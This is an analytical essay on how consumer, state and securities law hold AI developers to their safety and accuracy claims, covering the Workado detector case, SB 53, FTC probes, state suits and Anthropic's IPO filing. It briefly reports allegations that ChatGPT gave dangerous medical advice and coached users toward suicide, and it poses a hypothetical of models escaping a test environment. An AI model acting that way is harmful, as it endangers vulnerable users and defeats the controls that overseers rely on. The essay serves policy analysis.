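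Workado sold a tool, at one point for $49 a month, that it said could tell human writing from AI writing with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleges that the company neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Norwegian students had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on abstracts of research papers and published their results. Workado's mistake was to take its figure from their results on academic text. On other text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and the model caught only 53.2 per cent of AI writing.

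The FTC's own account of these figures shows how easily two measures can be confused. Its press release gives 53 per cent as the tool's accuracy, whereas the complaint gives it as the share of AI text the tool detected. If half the non-academic texts were AI-generated and both figures came from the same test, the tool must have classified about 96 per cent of human texts correctly. It would then be 57 per cent accurate on a collection that was nine-tenths AI writing and 92 per cent accurate on one that was nine-tenths human writing. An advertiser could therefore report either accuracy figure for the same tool by choosing the mix of texts.

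Under a 2025 settlement with the FTC, Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has and keeps competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company must also post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions. It did not include a fine, but each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

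The students' method was public, which let the FTC show that the 98.3 per cent figure did not apply to marketing copy. Documenting a method therefore protects a company only if the method supports the claim. A developer would make the same mistake if it tested a model with safeguards on, published the full method and then said the model "cannot help make weapons".

### Frontier developers and the claims they make

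California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies this kind of rule to catastrophic risk. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, test for dangerous abilities, use outside evaluators and respond to what they find. They must follow the framework and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages it, or whether a large developer is complying with its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

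SB 53's rule against false claims makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A written method would help a developer rely on this exception, particularly if the developer recorded its pass mark before the test. Official methods get a smaller advantage, because the developer's framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the developer still chooses its own tests.

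The law also gives developers an incentive to promise little, because the Attorney General can more easily enforce a commitment to test 200 novices than a promise of "appropriate testing". The penalty may also be too small to influence a large company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue.

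Federal regulators have started to examine what developers say. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that on 30 September the FTC confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, opened in the summer. It concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency had demanded documents about recent safety incidents. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists marketing materials among the documents, which would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that when the FTC confirmed the investigation,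 it had not said whether it had found any violation.

Eight states went further and sued OpenAI in October, each in its own courts. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* quotes Iowa's attorney general, who says the company "claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people towards suicide. OpenAI has defended its safety measures. The cases could test whether "safe" is a factual claim that needs evidence. If the courts decide that it is, companies will have to define the word or avoid it.

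Securities law may prove the strongest of these rules, because investors can lose far more than any regulator can collect. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue without proving intent if such a filing contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. In a hypothetical case where a company sells $50 billion of shares and the price falls by 10 per cent when a misleading safety claim comes to light, investors could claim up to $5 billion, which is 5,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

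An opinion can mislead investors too. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume the company had made a proper inquiry. A developer that writes "we believe our model is below the threshold" is in a similar position, and a record of its tests would show the basis for its belief.

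Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company says it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes a warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

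These warnings protect the company and may well be sincere, but they contain no test results that anyone could check. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. A developer could face the same argument if it warned that its models might escape a test environment when they already had.

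### What official authorship adds

All these rules reward documentation, which is different from official status. A method can have either one without the other:

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| **Official** | Federal appliance tests | The White House's framework for testing AI models |
| **Developer's own** | The scoring scales and notable results in Anthropic's system cards | Internal evaluations that companies never describe |

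A developer could truthfully say that its model had passed the White House's secret test, but readers would not know what the model had done to pass. They would learn more from a developer that published its own method in full. A developer's public method is therefore better at preventing misleading claims than a government's secret one, unless readers trust the government enough to accept its word.

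Even when a method is public, official adoption adds something, most usefully comparability. Pieces and a rival can each define their hallucination rates clearly, but a hospital can't compare them if one counts summaries and the other counts statements. Disclosure lets an expert see this mismatch but doesn't remove it. A common test also allows a short claim to be honest, because buyers don't need to study the procedure behind a figure like "30 miles per gallon".

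An official procedure also limits a company's choice of which result to publish. A developer could write five sound methods, run them all and describe only the one with the most reassuring result. That could be deceptive, but the FTC would first have to learn about the other four. If the law specifies the test, a company's failure to publish the result is obvious.

Courts benefit as well. Federal law requires judges to accept the contents of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, without separate proof, and publication there counts as notice to everyone affected. Neither side therefore has to prove what a procedure published there required on the day of the claim. With a developer's own method, the two sides may first have to argue about which version applied and what its terms meant. A developer could avoid much of this by depositing dated copies with a regulator, so the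 advantage is not unique to official methods.

Official adoption does not make a method valid. A bad official appliance test would make every manufacturer's claim comparable but equally misleading. Consumer law already accepts a developer's method if experts consider it sound. The argument from false claims therefore strongly supports written, public methods. It gives only moderate support to official ones, mostly because they make claims comparable.

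### Saying less, or reporting only the official test

A company that fears punishment for misleading claims can stop making claims, and the law mostly allows this. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the main federal rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure silence. Consumer law likewise punishes omissions mainly when they make something else misleading. A developer that ran a careful pathogen study and published a worrying result would therefore take more legal risk than one that published nothing, which would be bad for safety.

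Appliance law avoids this by also requiring companies to disclose test figures. The section after the one on test procedures requires the FTC to write labelling rules, and according to an FTC (2018) document on those rules, the figures come from the same federal tests. A manufacturer therefore cannot hide a refrigerator's high energy use by leaving the figure off the label. SB 53 similarly requires developers both to publish information and to avoid misleading statements, but it does not require them to report a common figure. A legislature could require such a figure for each dangerous ability once a reasonable test for it existed. Until then, it could require developers to report the method and result of every major test they ran.

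Companies might also publish only the official result. Suppose an official test finds no increase in novices' success, while the developer's own larger study finds that their success doubles. "Our model passed the official test" would be literally true but could still be deceptive, because readers would take it as reassurance that the developer knew to be unjustified. But outsiders would rarely find out about the second study, and the developer might decide not to run its own study at all.

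The fuel-economy guide addresses the reverse problem by requiring advertisers who cite their own test to show the official figure too. An AI rule could do the same, and could also require a developer that publicises an official pass to disclose any of its own results that point the other way. Registering tests in advance, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest, would make such results harder to hide, because people would ask about a registered study with no reported result. Registration would not help if a developer chose never to look for new dangers, so the official method would still have to require that search.
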